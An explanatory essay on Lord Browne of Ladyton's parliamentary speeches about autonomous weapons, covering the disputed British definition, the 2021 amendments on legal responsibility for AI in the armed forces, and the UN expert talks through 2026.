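# Des Browne's House of Lords speeches on artificial intelligence, autonomy and defence

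## Des Browne's career and how peers question ministers

Desmond Browne, Lord Browne of Ladyton, is a Scottish lawyer and Labour politician. He was the United Kingdom's Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008 and sat in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of Parliament, from July 2010 to February 2026. There he pressed ministers to say what they counted as an autonomous weapon and who would be legally responsible if such a weapon killed someone unlawfully. He later also asked for regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) outside the armed forces.

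### Career and declared interests

Browne had a 25-year legal career before entering politics, according to *Desmond Henry Browne, Baron Browne of Ladyton*, a profile by Afrobarometer, an African polling institute that he advises. He entered the House of Commons at the general election of 1 May 1997 as MP for Kilmarnock and Loudoun, in the west of Scotland, and did not stand again in 2010. TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Browne of Ladyton* lists several ministerial posts from 2001, including Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending. He ran the Ministry of Defence from 5 May 2006 to 3 October 2008, and was also Scottish Secretary for the last fifteen months of that time.

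Browne joined the Lords on 27 July 2010. In his farewell speech, he recalled agreeing to join only if he could vote to reform the House, and possibly to abolish his own seat (Parallel Parliament, *UK Development Partnership Assistance Debate*, 2026, republished from Hansard, the official record). Apart from eleven months as a Labour spokesman on Scotland in 2011 and 2012, he spoke from the back benches, with no post in the government or on his party's front bench. The Lord Speaker announced his retirement on 23 February 2026, effective that day (Westminster Brief, *Retirement of a Member*, 2026).

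Peers must declare outside interests that bear on a debate. When Browne spoke on defence, he usually named the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to reduce the dangers of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. He was its vice-chair and had a consultancy contract with it. He declared both roles in February 2022, in a speech on Ukraine reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *63 Lord Browne of Ladyton debates involving the Ministry of Defence*, and again in November 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *President Trump* (2025). In the Ukraine speech he also declared that he chaired the European Leadership Network, a security policy group he had helped found.

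Browne made his first declaration of interests in a debate on AI in November 2018. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), he drew attention to the Initiative's "nascent collaboration" with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to human survival. He said he had met experts there the week before, and he quoted one of its researchers, Shahar Avin, at length in support of British leadership in the talks on autonomous weapons. Browne became a visiting researcher at the Centre and declared this interest to a Lords committee. Another visiting researcher there, Taniel Yusef, gave evidence in June 2023 to the AI in Weapons Systems Committee, of which Browne was a member, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

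These ties matter because some of the experts he relied on belonged to his own circle, so their agreement with him is weaker support than agreement from strangers would be. Consolidate's *Lord Browne of Ladyton*, a copy of the register of interests, lists modest travel support from NTI, which paid for his flights and accommodation at the Munich Security Conference in 2024 and 2025. It seems more useful to allow for his habits of thought than for this funding. Browne spent much of his time in the Lords on nuclear disarmament, and people from that field tend to favour treaties and civilian control of weapons. He also had an advisory role at ControlAI, which campaigns on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across all domains.

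In May 2022, Browne told peers that he had prejudices about autonomous weapons, but that he thought them "informed prejudices" (Parallel Parliament, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*, 2022). He did not treat his years at the Ministry of Defence as a qualification in AI. In November 2021, he said he was far from satisfied that he or any serving minister understood these weapons well enough to keep their military enthusiasts under control (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces Bill Debate*, 2021).

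### How a backbench peer gets an answer

A backbencher in the Lords cannot make the government change its policy, but he has several ways to make a minister reply in public.

The quickest way to question a minister is the oral question. A peer asks a question that the House has had notice of, a minister answers, and other peers follow with short supplementary questions. TheyWorkForYou lists one of Browne's supplementary questions among his last contributions. He asked whether the absence of regulation often impedes innovation, given that some developers of superintelligent AI had asked for tighter controls. A written question goes to a department, which answers in print. Browne used one to ask how a planned technology partnership with the United States would affect British regulation of the AI sector. In both cases the minister has to reply but need not say much. Browne began his last recorded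 contribution, on 4 February 2026, by complaining that ministers routinely refuse to answer questions about nuclear weapons "for obvious reasons".

Peers can say more in a take-note debate. The motion is only that the House "takes note" of a report or subject, so agreeing to it decides nothing, and the debate's value lies in the speeches and the minister's reply at the end. In the November 2018 debate, Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, moved that the House take note of the committee's report (Parallel Parliament, 2018). The crossbencher Lord Ravensdale moved a take-note motion on advanced AI and its regulation on 24 July 2023. Browne used his few minutes in that debate to put what he called "diagnostic questions" to the minister (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023).

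Select committees allow the closest questioning. A small cross-party group of peers takes evidence for some months and publishes a report, and the government responds. Browne sat on the AI in Weapon Systems Committee throughout its existence, from 31 January to 23 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Browne of Ladyton*. On 7 September the committee questioned James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, along with a lieutenant general and a senior official. The transcript, another volume of the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), has 26 numbered questions, whereas a peer at question time may not get to ask even one. The House debated the committee's report in April 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) includes Browne's speech, in which he complained that the government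 still had no working definition of the weapons in question.

Peers can also question ministers through amendments to bills. UK Parliament's *Public bills*, a chapter of the official guide to procedure, lists five main stages for a bill in the Lords: first reading, second reading, committee, report and third reading. Second reading is for the principles of the bill. Detailed amendment begins in committee, and on a long and complex bill at least 14 days should pass between the end of that stage and the start of report. According to *Stages of a Bill through the House*, by the Green peer Jenny Jones, peers usually debate all their amendments in committee and withdraw them without a vote, then bring back the important ones at report and force a vote on any that have enough support.

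Many of these amendments are "probing", meaning that the peer who moves one wants a statement from the government and does not expect to change the bill. A vote can close a subject, since peers may amend a bill at third reading only on an issue that the House has not already fully considered and voted on, according to UK Parliament. A peer who withdraws an amendment can still bring it back, which gives the minister a reason to offer something. On 11 March 2021 the minister made Browne such an offer after he had moved an amendment about AI to the Overseas Operations Bill. She invited him to a meeting and said she hoped he would withdraw in light of the offer. He accepted the meeting and her promise to answer peers' questions by letter, but warned her that the amendment might return, according to Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill Debate* (2021).

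The proposal returned as an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill on 8 November 2021. Browne could not put it to a vote that day because it was debated in a Grand Committee, which sits outside the chamber and does not hold votes. Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2021) reproduces the speech given in response by Baroness Goldie, the Conservative defence minister. She said that the ministry hoped to publish a defence AI strategy "in the coming months". She also explained "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that ministers had been using without defining it. It meant that a person exercises some form of control over the effect of a weapon, in a way that satisfies the law of war. That control could be exercised in real time or by setting clear limits beforehand.

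Browne withdrew the amendment. Fifteen days later, at report stage, he cited the Hansard column numbers and read parts of the minister's assurances back to her. In May 2022, when the strategy had still not been published, he obtained a new assurance that it would appear before the summer recess, and he reminded the House of this a week later. By July 2023 he was quoting from the published strategy.

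The amendment's effect was modest. Goldie pointed out that the commitment to publish was already in the government's National AI Strategy, so on that point Browne gained only a rough date and a public repetition. Goldie's explanation of the phrase was more useful because it showed peers how little the phrase required. A system that chose its own targets within limits set in advance might satisfy it. She gave this explanation in answer to another peer, the Liberal Democrat Baroness Smith of Newnham, who had joined the debate to ask for it. None of this bound the government in law, although a minister's words on the record make it awkward for the next minister to say something different.

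### The terms he used

Readers of Browne's speeches need some vocabulary from arms control and the law of war. A *remotely operated weapon* is an uncrewed weapon whose targets a person chooses from a distance. Most armed drones are of this kind. In March 2021 he gave the example of an operator in a UK control room who flies a drone in support of troops abroad. That operator is far from the target but is clearly the one who decides to fire.

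An *autonomous weapon system* (AWS) can select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. "Lethal autonomous weapons", or LAWS, means much the same. States dispute the exact definition, and for years Britain's differed from those of its allies. The case Browne cited most directly was a drone in Libya in March 2020, which a UN report described as hunting down retreating forces. In November 2021 he told peers that the report did not explicitly say that the drone had killed anyone, but six months later he told them that the UN had reported an autonomous drone killing people. The first account is more reliable because it rests on the wording of the report.

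*Meaningful human control* means that a person keeps real control over a weapon's use of force. In 2022 Browne explained the need for it through the Post Office Horizon scandal. From 1999 English courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was explicit evidence to the contrary. In the years that followed, the Post Office and other prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 people who ran post office branches, using accounts from Horizon, a faulty computer system. Browne argued that for machines that kill, the law would need either the opposite presumption or meaningful human control. The comparison is a good warning against trusting a machine by default. It helps less in deciding what control requires, because a court looks at evidence afterwards, while a commander has to exercise control before or during an attack.

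*International humanitarian law* (IHL) governs conduct in war. For instance, it permits a soldier to kill an enemy fighter in combat but forbids him to murder a civilian. It assumes that a person can be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Browne feared an accountability gap, in which a machine killed someone unlawfully and nobody could properly stand trial for it.

An *Article 36 review* is the legal check that a state must make of any new weapon under Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. If British forces wanted a drone that picked its own targets, lawyers would first have to assess whether the forces could ever use it lawfully. Goldie assured peers in 2021 that all new military capabilities go through such a review. Browne accepted this but asked why the UK did not publish the results when, by his count, eight other countries did.

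The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons states consider excessively cruel or injurious. Its members handed the question of autonomous weapons to a Geneva-based group of governmental experts (GGE). In 2018 Browne said the group had met that August, failed to agree on what an autonomous weapon was, and recommended that it meet again the next year, as it had recommended in each of the previous two years.

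### The limits of the record

Browne's parliamentary record is now complete, and AI is a small part of it. Westminster Brief's *Lord Browne of Ladyton* lists 25 sittings between June 2025 and February 2026, on subjects from cluster munitions to the drink-drive limit, and only one of them has AI in its title. In his farewell speech, he looked back on his time in the Lords and named nuclear disarmament, net zero and greater equity in government policy, but did not mention AI.

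His record of speeches also ends shortly before an obvious occasion for another. Parliament has to renew the legislation that governs the armed forces every five years, and he had used the 2021 renewal to propose his amendments. The government introduced the next Armed Forces Bill in the Commons on 15 January 2026, and it reached the Lords on 23 June, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Browne retired between those dates, on 23 February. The bill's clause on drones would let defence personnel in the UK use approved equipment to stop drones that threaten military property or activities. Any attempt in the Lords to add a provision on Britain's own autonomous weapons was left to other peers.

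## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Browne devoted his speech of 19 November 2018 to autonomous weapons. The Lords were debating a report by their committee on AI, which had criticised Britain's definition of these weapons. The committee found that the definition differed from those of most other NATO countries, including the United States, according to PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’*.

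### The British definition and his objections to it

The Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system could choose between courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control", although a person might still be overseeing it. The ministry called a system "automated" if it only followed preset rules in response to its sensors. A drone that circles over an area and dives at any radar that starts transmitting is autonomous on the usual definition, because it selects and attacks its target without an operator. On the British definition it was only automated, because it did not understand its commander's intent.

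Browne agreed with the committee that Britain should align its definition with those of other countries. Parallel Parliament reproduces his four objections to the existing definition. He said it depended on there being no difference between "automatic" and "autonomous", and that it limited Britain's part in the international debate because Britain was speaking a different language. He also said it restricted the country's ability to show moral and ethical leadership, and hindered agreement on a definition, which he described as the primary purpose of the CCW talks.

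Browne's objection about "automatic" and "autonomous" gets the ministry's position backwards. Lord Clement-Jones, the committee's chairman, told peers that the ministry relied on a distinction between automated and autonomous weapons "which no other country shares", according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). That account fits the ministry's doctrine. Browne may have misspoken, since he praised Clement-Jones's explanation, and his complaint still holds because a state that sets such a high bar for autonomy is discussing different machines from everyone else. His claim that the definition held up the talks is more doubtful. He quoted the researcher Shahar Avin, who complained of little constructive engagement from the major military powers, and it is hard to see why changing the British definition would have altered that.

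Browne said that almost every delegate to the talks had argued that humans should keep ultimate control over weapons, yet the experts had agreed only to keep talking. The government's policy was to await the outcome and meanwhile keep its own definition. "I suggest to the Government that this expert discussion will never end," he told the minister. He wanted the CCW's member states, which were meeting in Geneva later that week, to take the matter back from the experts and negotiate rules that kept the decision to use lethal force under human control.

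Browne also asked the House to set up a full inquiry into military AI straight away. The committee had lacked the time to examine the subject but had said that it merited one. The committee had also proposed that a panel of military and AI experts agree a new definition within eight months. Browne thought this too narrow because, he said, the whole of society had a stake in the matter. He asked for a "broad and ongoing UK conversation" that would include members of both Houses, who had been largely silent.

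Lord Henley, a business minister, told the House of Lords that the government continued to engage on the subject and that he would not want to go much further than that. He took Browne to be asking the government for an inquiry, although Browne had asked the House for one. Henley said he was sure the Foreign Office would take note, but he did not mention the definition, on which Clement-Jones had also asked him to comment.

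By May 2022 the government had agreed in principle that British definitions should not diverge from those of allies. It had then compared the various definitions at length and promised to keep them under review. Browne told peers that this response alone justified the warning against complacency in the title of the Lords Liaison Committee's follow-up report.

### The committee of 2023

The House set up the AI in Weapon Systems Committee in January 2023, more than four years after Browne had asked for an inquiry. Clement-Jones suggested it, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), so he deserves at least as much credit as Browne. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. It was the inquiry Browne had wanted, but hardly the public conversation he had also wanted. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that made one of the submissions, complained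 that the members came entirely from the country's political and military establishment and that some struggled with the technical concepts. Browne, a former Defence Secretary, sat with a former chief of the defence staff and another former defence minister.

An exchange with witnesses shows why autonomous weapons were hard to define. Members asked campaigners from Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, about Phalanx, an anti-missile gun on Royal Navy ships. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative member, recalled in the House of Lords (2024) that the campaigners said their concerns did not apply to it. Yet in automatic mode, Phalanx selects and engages targets without an operator. Anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons but keep Phalanx needs a definition or an exemption that separates a gun defending a ship against missiles from a drone that targets people.

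The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It recommended that the government adopt an operational definition, one that officials could use to make policy. It proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. A partially autonomous weapon would be one with some autonomy in functions such as identifying or intercepting a target.

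In its written response of February 2024, the government accepted much of the report. It committed to meaningful human control and human accountability throughout the life of a system, and agreed to be more open about the advice of its ethics panel. But it refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. Lord Lisvane, the crossbencher who had chaired the committee, read out the ministry's two reasons when the House debated the report. The first was that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". The second was that an overly narrow definition could soon be out of date and might "inadvertently hinder progress in international discussions".

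### The debate of April 2024

In that debate, on 19 April 2024, Browne spoke only about the missing definition. His speech, in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* (2024), mocked the ministry's sentence about literal interpretation, which reminded him of William Pitt's oratory, in which the essayist William Hazlitt had found "evasive dexterity, and perplexing formality". The mockery was fair, because a government that keeps using a term after it has picked up extra meanings has more reason to say which one it intends.

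The ministry's worry that a definition would become outdated is more serious. Browne answered that a provisional definition would do, since it could change with the technology and would show what the government thought in the meantime. Without one, peers had to guess. They understood that the government used NATO's definition of "autonomous", which describes a system that decides and acts to reach desired goals within defined parameters, by a course that may be unpredictable. Browne objected that this left "desired", "goals", "unpredictable" and, "extraordinarily", "parameters" undefined. As a general complaint this asks too much, since every definition has to leave some words undefined. But he was right to single out "parameters", because an order to search one square kilometre for ten minutes and an order to search a whole country for a month both set parameters.

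Browne supported his case with evidence two academics had given the committee. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had said that the lack of specificity was creating damaging ambiguity in cooperation between governments. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher, had warned that unscrupulous states could develop autonomous weapons without calling them that. Browne relied on these experts' opinions and gave no example of either problem.

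The Earl of Minto, the Conservative defence minister, replied at the end of the debate, after Browne had left the chamber. He said that international humanitarian law already governed these weapons and that defining them would not strengthen their lawful use. He also feared that states which ignored the law could use a definition in negotiations to constrain the "legitimate research of responsible nations". For the same reason he opposed a swift international agreement, which he called "a gift to our adversaries". He said the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a weapon's life, although the ministry had said in 2021 that limits set in advance could meet that requirement.

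Taddeo worried that unscrupulous states would exploit the lack of a definition, while Minto worried that they would exploit any definition that was agreed. His objection is reasonable against a definition in a treaty, but it has much less force against the working definition Browne had asked for, which Britain could write for its own use and revise when it liked.

### Whether regulation needs a definition

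Browne's argument in 2024 comes down to four steps:

1. A government cannot make or negotiate rules for a kind of weapon unless it can say, at least provisionally, which weapons it means.
2. The British government could not say which weapons it meant.
3. A provisional definition can change with the technology, so rapid change is no reason to do without one.
4. Britain should therefore adopt a provisional definition.

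Some rules can govern autonomous weapons without defining them. Much of the law of war regulates conduct, whatever the weapon. A commander may not target civilians with a rifle or with a drone that picks its own targets, and a court can apply that rule without deciding whether the drone is autonomous. If the existing law is enough, as ministers held, Britain can manage without a definition. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former chief of the defence staff who sat on the committee, gave this view some support. He said members had come to see how well regulated lethal force already was, at least in the armed forces of "more civilised societies". He had declared advisory roles with three companies interested in AI for defence.

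A ban or a special safeguard, by contrast, covers only some weapons, and the people who build and use them have to know which. Browne had made this point on behalf of manufacturers in May 2022. He said leaders of the German engineering industry had just asked the European Union for tighter rules on autonomous weapons, because they needed to know where the line was and could not be expected to draw it themselves.

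Minto also assured peers that the United Kingdom possessed no fully autonomous weapons and had no intention of developing them, but the meaning of that assurance depends on a definition. Clement-Jones had pointed out earlier in the debate that the lack of a definition allowed the government to say this. It is unclear, for instance, whether the assurance takes account of Phalanx in its automatic mode. A minister who promises not to build a class of weapon ought to be able to describe that class. This is a stronger reason for Browne's conclusion than any argument about treaties, because it would hold even if no treaty were in prospect.

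Negotiations can start without an agreed definition. In February 2007 a group of governments meeting in Oslo set out to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". They decided which weapons those were during the negotiations that followed and agreed a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, while Browne was Defence Secretary. In 2018 he took much the same approach to autonomous weapons, accepting that "important technical issues about definition remain" but saying that the time for discussion was over. This seems to conflict with his 2024 speech, in which he asked how Britain could engage in regulating these weapons without "even provisional words" to define them. The two speeches are consistent if he thought that each state should bring a working definition to the talks and that they could agree a common one later.

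The US Defense Department has had a working definition since 2012, which suggests that one is feasible, but people still dispute what it covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, recommended updating it, which is roughly how Browne expected a provisional definition to be revised.

### The expert talks since 2018

The expert discussion is still going on, eight years after Browne said it would never end. The CCW's member states decided to set up the expert group in 2016 and have reconvened it every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told it to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let delegations discuss what rules might contain before deciding whether they would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days between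 2024 and 2026. At its second session in 2024 the Dutch chairman put forward a draft known as the rolling text, and delegations then worked through successive versions of it.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, including an agreed description of the kind it had failed to reach in 2018. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage targets with fatal results without its operator stepping in. This description does not require a machine to understand its commander's intent, and it is much closer to what Browne and the 2018 committee wanted than to the British definition they had criticised.

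The wording may be too broad, although the Ministry of Defence had worried about a definition that was too narrow. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari called the wording a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The final text dropped that condition. Sari argued that it might now cover any sensor that can contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to review such equipment under Article 36.

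Negotiations did not follow, which suggests that disagreement over the definition was not the main obstacle to a treaty. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the 128 member states from authorising treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so these states could block negotiations even though campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding agreement or open to one. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years (2027 and 2028) to draft an instrument and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding.

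Browne was right about how long the talks would last, and the treaty negotiations he called for in 2018 have still not begun. He was too pessimistic about the experts, who did agree on a definition. He also seems to have overestimated how much a definition would change. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These governments were objecting to limits on the weapons, and a better definition would not have persuaded them.

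Britain has moved closer to Browne on the definition than on the treaty. In a November 2025 working paper, the United Kingdom (2025) backed the rolling text as the basis for further discussion and named the characterisation of these weapons as a key issue. Two months earlier, it had not joined the 42 states, including France and Germany, that declared the text ready for negotiation. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36, criticised this silence. In September 2026, the British delegation warmly welcomed the consensus report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but it did not call for a treaty.

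The following month, Uma Kumaran, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Her answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), covered a UN resolution, an international process on responsible military AI and work with NATO, but did not mention a treaty or a definition. The omission proves little, because the question was about military AI in general. Still, Britain's agreement to wording in Geneva does not oblige the Ministry of Defence to use that wording at home.

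### Uncrewed and cheap weapons

Browne also spoke about cheap and uncrewed weapons. Many of these are remotely operated, so they raise a different question from autonomy. He raised the subject on 18 May 2022, in a speech on the war in Ukraine during the debate on the Queen's Speech, which sets out the government's programme for the year. By his account, the minister replied only with the assurance about the defence AI strategy.

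A week later he explained how the war might lead from one kind of weapon to the other. Ukraine was using Clearview AI's facial recognition software to find dead Russian soldiers' social media profiles so that it could notify their relatives. If software could also identify living soldiers, Browne said, someone could build it into a system that directed lethal force. This is plausible, although such a weapon would have to do more than recognise faces. He declined to repeat unconfirmed reports of autonomous weapons in Ukraine because most of the evidence was speculation.

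On 29 February 2024, Browne asked whether uncrewed submarines would supersede crewed ones. His question concerned AUKUS, the pact under which Britain and the United States are helping Australia to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. These submarines cost billions of pounds each and take many years to build, so it matters whether cheaper uncrewed vessels could do the same work by the time the submarines enter service. A definition of autonomy would not answer that question, but autonomy would still be relevant if the uncrewed vessels carried weapons, because radio waves travel poorly through seawater and an operator ashore could not easily approve each attack.

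## Legal responsibility when armed forces use AI: the 2021 amendments

In 2021 Browne tried three times to make the government review what AI would mean for the legal position of British service personnel. He began with the Overseas Operations Bill, which was meant to protect them from prosecution over old allegations. A prosecution for an alleged crime on an operation abroad can go ahead after five years only in "exceptional cases", according to Drone Wars UK's *The Overseas Operations Act, drone strikes, and the presumption of lawfulness* (2021). Browne disliked the bill. He thought the real problem was slow and poor investigation, and he called the new restriction a de facto statute of limitations on war crimes. But the bill gave him a chance to ask about people who fight with new technology.

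### The three versions

Browne moved Amendment 32 on 11 March 2021. It would have given the Defence Secretary three months from the passing of the Act to commission a review, and the review a year to report to Parliament. Its subject was what increasing autonomy, "including in weapons systems", meant for legal proceedings against personnel over operations abroad. It also had to recommend "favourable legal environments" for British forces overseas. The text in Parallel Parliament lists three matters for the review to consider:

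- the protection and guidance that personnel needed to minimise the risk of legal proceedings
- how British and international law on overseas operations needed updating
- what new technologies might come from the ministry, its allies and private companies

Amendment 59 to the Armed Forces Bill was the same clause with trivial wording changes. It appears in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2021) on a sheet dated 13 September, eight weeks before the debate of 8 November.

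Browne rewrote the clause for the report stage on 23 November, when it became Amendment 29. He took "liability" out of the title and removed every reference to overseas operations, so the review would have covered a drone operator in Britain whether or not the law treated her work as an overseas operation. He also added a fourth matter for the review, Britain's part in efforts to secure "a new legally binding instrument" on new technologies in war. Ministers would have had to account for their policy towards such a treaty, though the amendment did not commit Britain to one.

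Browne explained the addition in a speech printed in Hansard's *All 15 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 23rd Nov 2021* (2021). He said 68 countries wanted a new legal instrument on autonomous weapons. None belonged to NATO, but Belgium seemed close to becoming the first member to join them. He expected frustrated states to leave the UN talks and write their own treaty, as others had done with landmines and cluster munitions. He wanted Britain to decide its position before that happened. Baroness Goldie, the defence minister, had said on 1 November that Britain was unconvinced by calls for a binding instrument. Her reply on 23 November did not mention the new subsection.

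Browne called this the fourth debate on the amendment "or a variant of it", although he had moved it only three times. He was probably also counting the report stage of the Overseas Operations Bill in April 2021, where he raised the subject while speaking on somebody else's amendment, about time limits for civil claims. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments on Report* (2021), which runs to 23 March, contains no clause on AI.

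### The drone operator

The bill covered conduct outside the British Islands by people deployed on overseas operations. In March Browne asked whether it also covered an operator who flies a drone from a control room in the UK in support of troops abroad. He said that unless the government could answer yes, Parliament needed his amendment or something like it.

Goldie could not answer on the day. According to Hansard (2021), she said the effect of new technology on the law of the battlefield was outside the bill's remit and offered to write. UK Parliament's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021* (2021) lists her letter of 25 March among the bill's papers, and Browne read part of it to the House in April. She wrote that the ministry considered drone pilots in Britain to be part of an overseas operation, but had deliberately left them out of the bill because they did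 not face attack and could record decisions and keep evidence more easily than troops in the field. Others who took part remotely in future might be left out for the same reasons.

By Browne's own test, this answer justified the amendment, but he chose to attack the answer as unequal treatment. Ministers had said that the European Convention on Human Rights prevented them from exempting service personnel from the bill's time limits on civil claims, because an exemption would treat personnel differently from civilian staff deployed alongside them. According to Parallel Parliament, Browne asked how ministers could then treat a drone pilot differently from a soldier on the same operation.

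He had caught the government in an awkward position, but the letter gave reasons for the difference. It is harder to try a soldier fairly years after a firefight if he was under attack and nobody kept proper records. That argument is weaker for someone in a control room. Browne had also pointed out that drone crews may suffer more mental trauma than other personnel, citing a Reaper squadron commander who told the BBC this in 2015. That is a good reason to look after them, but less obviously a reason to shield them from prosecution.

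Drone Wars UK saw the letter as evidence of a presumption that drone strikes are lawful and that their crews therefore need no protection. The group did not want the protection extended, because it thought the Act should never have passed. Its reading is possible, but the letter's two reasons concern danger and evidence, and neither depends on how accurate or lawful the strikes are.

### The missile, the Libyan drone and the 24-year-old

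In November Browne turned to machines that make more of the decision. He quoted Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who had commanded coalition forces in Afghanistan. McChrystal said armed forces would certainly give AI control over lethal strikes, because a hypersonic missile heading for an aircraft carrier leaves no time for people to track it or for senior leaders to decide.

Goldie used almost the same case against him a fortnight later. She asked whether people would really worry about a system that defended a Royal Navy ship against hypersonic threats. Such a system could kill, she said, but "in many ways" people would not consider it fully autonomous, even if it opened fire faster than a human could react. By the usual definition, it is autonomous. Her example shows that an autonomous weapon can be acceptable when its targets are missiles and its crew decides when to switch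 it on. If it shot down an airliner, investigators would know to question the crew first. We can infer much less from her example about a weapon that searches a town for people.

The drone reported in Libya in March 2020 was closer to what Browne feared. He told peers that "it certainly tried to" kill people, which is more than the UN report supports. Later in the sentence he quoted, the UN experts wrote that the retreating forces were attacked by remotely piloted drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone. They wrote that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that one had picked its own target in that attack. This uncertainty matters for Browne's argument because a prosecutor who cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the target has trouble even before deciding whom to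 blame.

Browne's last example was a hypothetical 24-year-old soldier with some responsibility for these weapons, whom he wanted "to know with confidence that he or she is acting within the law". Lord Craig of Radley, a former chief of the defence staff who had signed the amendment, also wanted the legal position settled before the next operation. He said that asking people to risk their lives was a big thing, and that adding years of legal trouble afterwards was unacceptable.

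An Article 36 review would not give the 24-year-old that confidence, because it only determines whether forces can lawfully use a weapon at all. She needs to know whether she can use it in a specific situation, such as at night in a village with civilians on the road. For that she needs training, limits on where and for how long the weapon may search, and a commander who has told her when to stop it. Browne's request for "guidance" was therefore the most practical part of the clause.

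### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Browne made his argument for an accountability gap on 8 November, in the speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament. He put much of it as questions, but the steps are fairly clear:

1. The laws of war assume that people can be held accountable for what they do in war.
2. A weapon cannot be held accountable.
3. If an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, it may be impossible to pin the crime on the soldier, the soldier's commanders, the manufacturer or the programmer.
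4. Without rules that compel meaningful human control, there will therefore be war crimes "with no war criminals to hold accountable".
5. The laws of war will then lose much of their power to deter.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Browne did little to prove. He listed the possible defendants and left his listeners to work out the difficulty with each. Lawyers have two standard replies.

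One argument is that commanders are already legally responsible for how they use weapons. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded market, knowing that it cannot tell fighters from civilians, can be guilty of a war crime whatever the weapon does next. He can also be guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop them. The second rule is hard to apply to machines, because a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. But a human commander still decides to launch it. A US government commission on AI, which Browne had quoted in March, judged that forces could lawfully use well-tested autonomous weapons, provided that a human commander or operator authorised their use.

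The other reply is that the state is responsible for what its armed forces do and can owe compensation. This helps the victims' families even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. It does little to deter wrongdoing, since the state pays and nobody goes to prison.

These replies narrow the gap in responsibility, but they do not cover the case in which a properly tested weapon, launched by a careful commander, kills a family for reasons nobody foresaw. Browne's phrase about war crimes without war criminals is a little imprecise here, because most war crimes require some guilty intent, and without it there may be no crime. Soldiers with ordinary weapons also kill civilians by honest mistake. The danger is that autonomy will make such deaths more common and harder to investigate, and will allow everyone involved to blame somebody else.

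Goldie had given the government's answer on 1 November: "It is not possible to transfer accountability to a machine." She said that humans remained responsible however autonomous the system was. The principle is hard to dispute, and Browne held it too, but it leaves open which human is responsible. A week later she listed the questions peers had put to her, including where in the chain of command responsibility for AI would lie, and admitted that the ministry did "not yet have all the answers".

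### Protecting soldiers and holding them to account

Browne's clause was in tension with his speech. The clause called for a review of how to minimise the risk of legal proceedings against personnel, but in the speech he warned that nobody would stand trial for war crimes. A review that recommended immunity for anyone who used an approved autonomous weapon would have met the wording of the clause and made the accountability gap worse.

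Browne seems to have been thinking of the guidance that personnel needed, in the words of the note attached to the last version, "to ensure that they comply with the law". A soldier with clear rules is less likely to break the law and so to end up in court. Browne also told peers that, in his experience, the laws of war work because people observe them and not because courts enforce them. This makes guidance for the 24-year-old more important than the threat of prosecuting her, although it does not fit easily with his worry about deterrence.

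At report stage he also called for elected politicians "at the highest level" to take responsibility for these weapons. This is compatible with protecting junior personnel, because the person who approves a weapon and sets its limits often knows more about its faults than the person who launches it.
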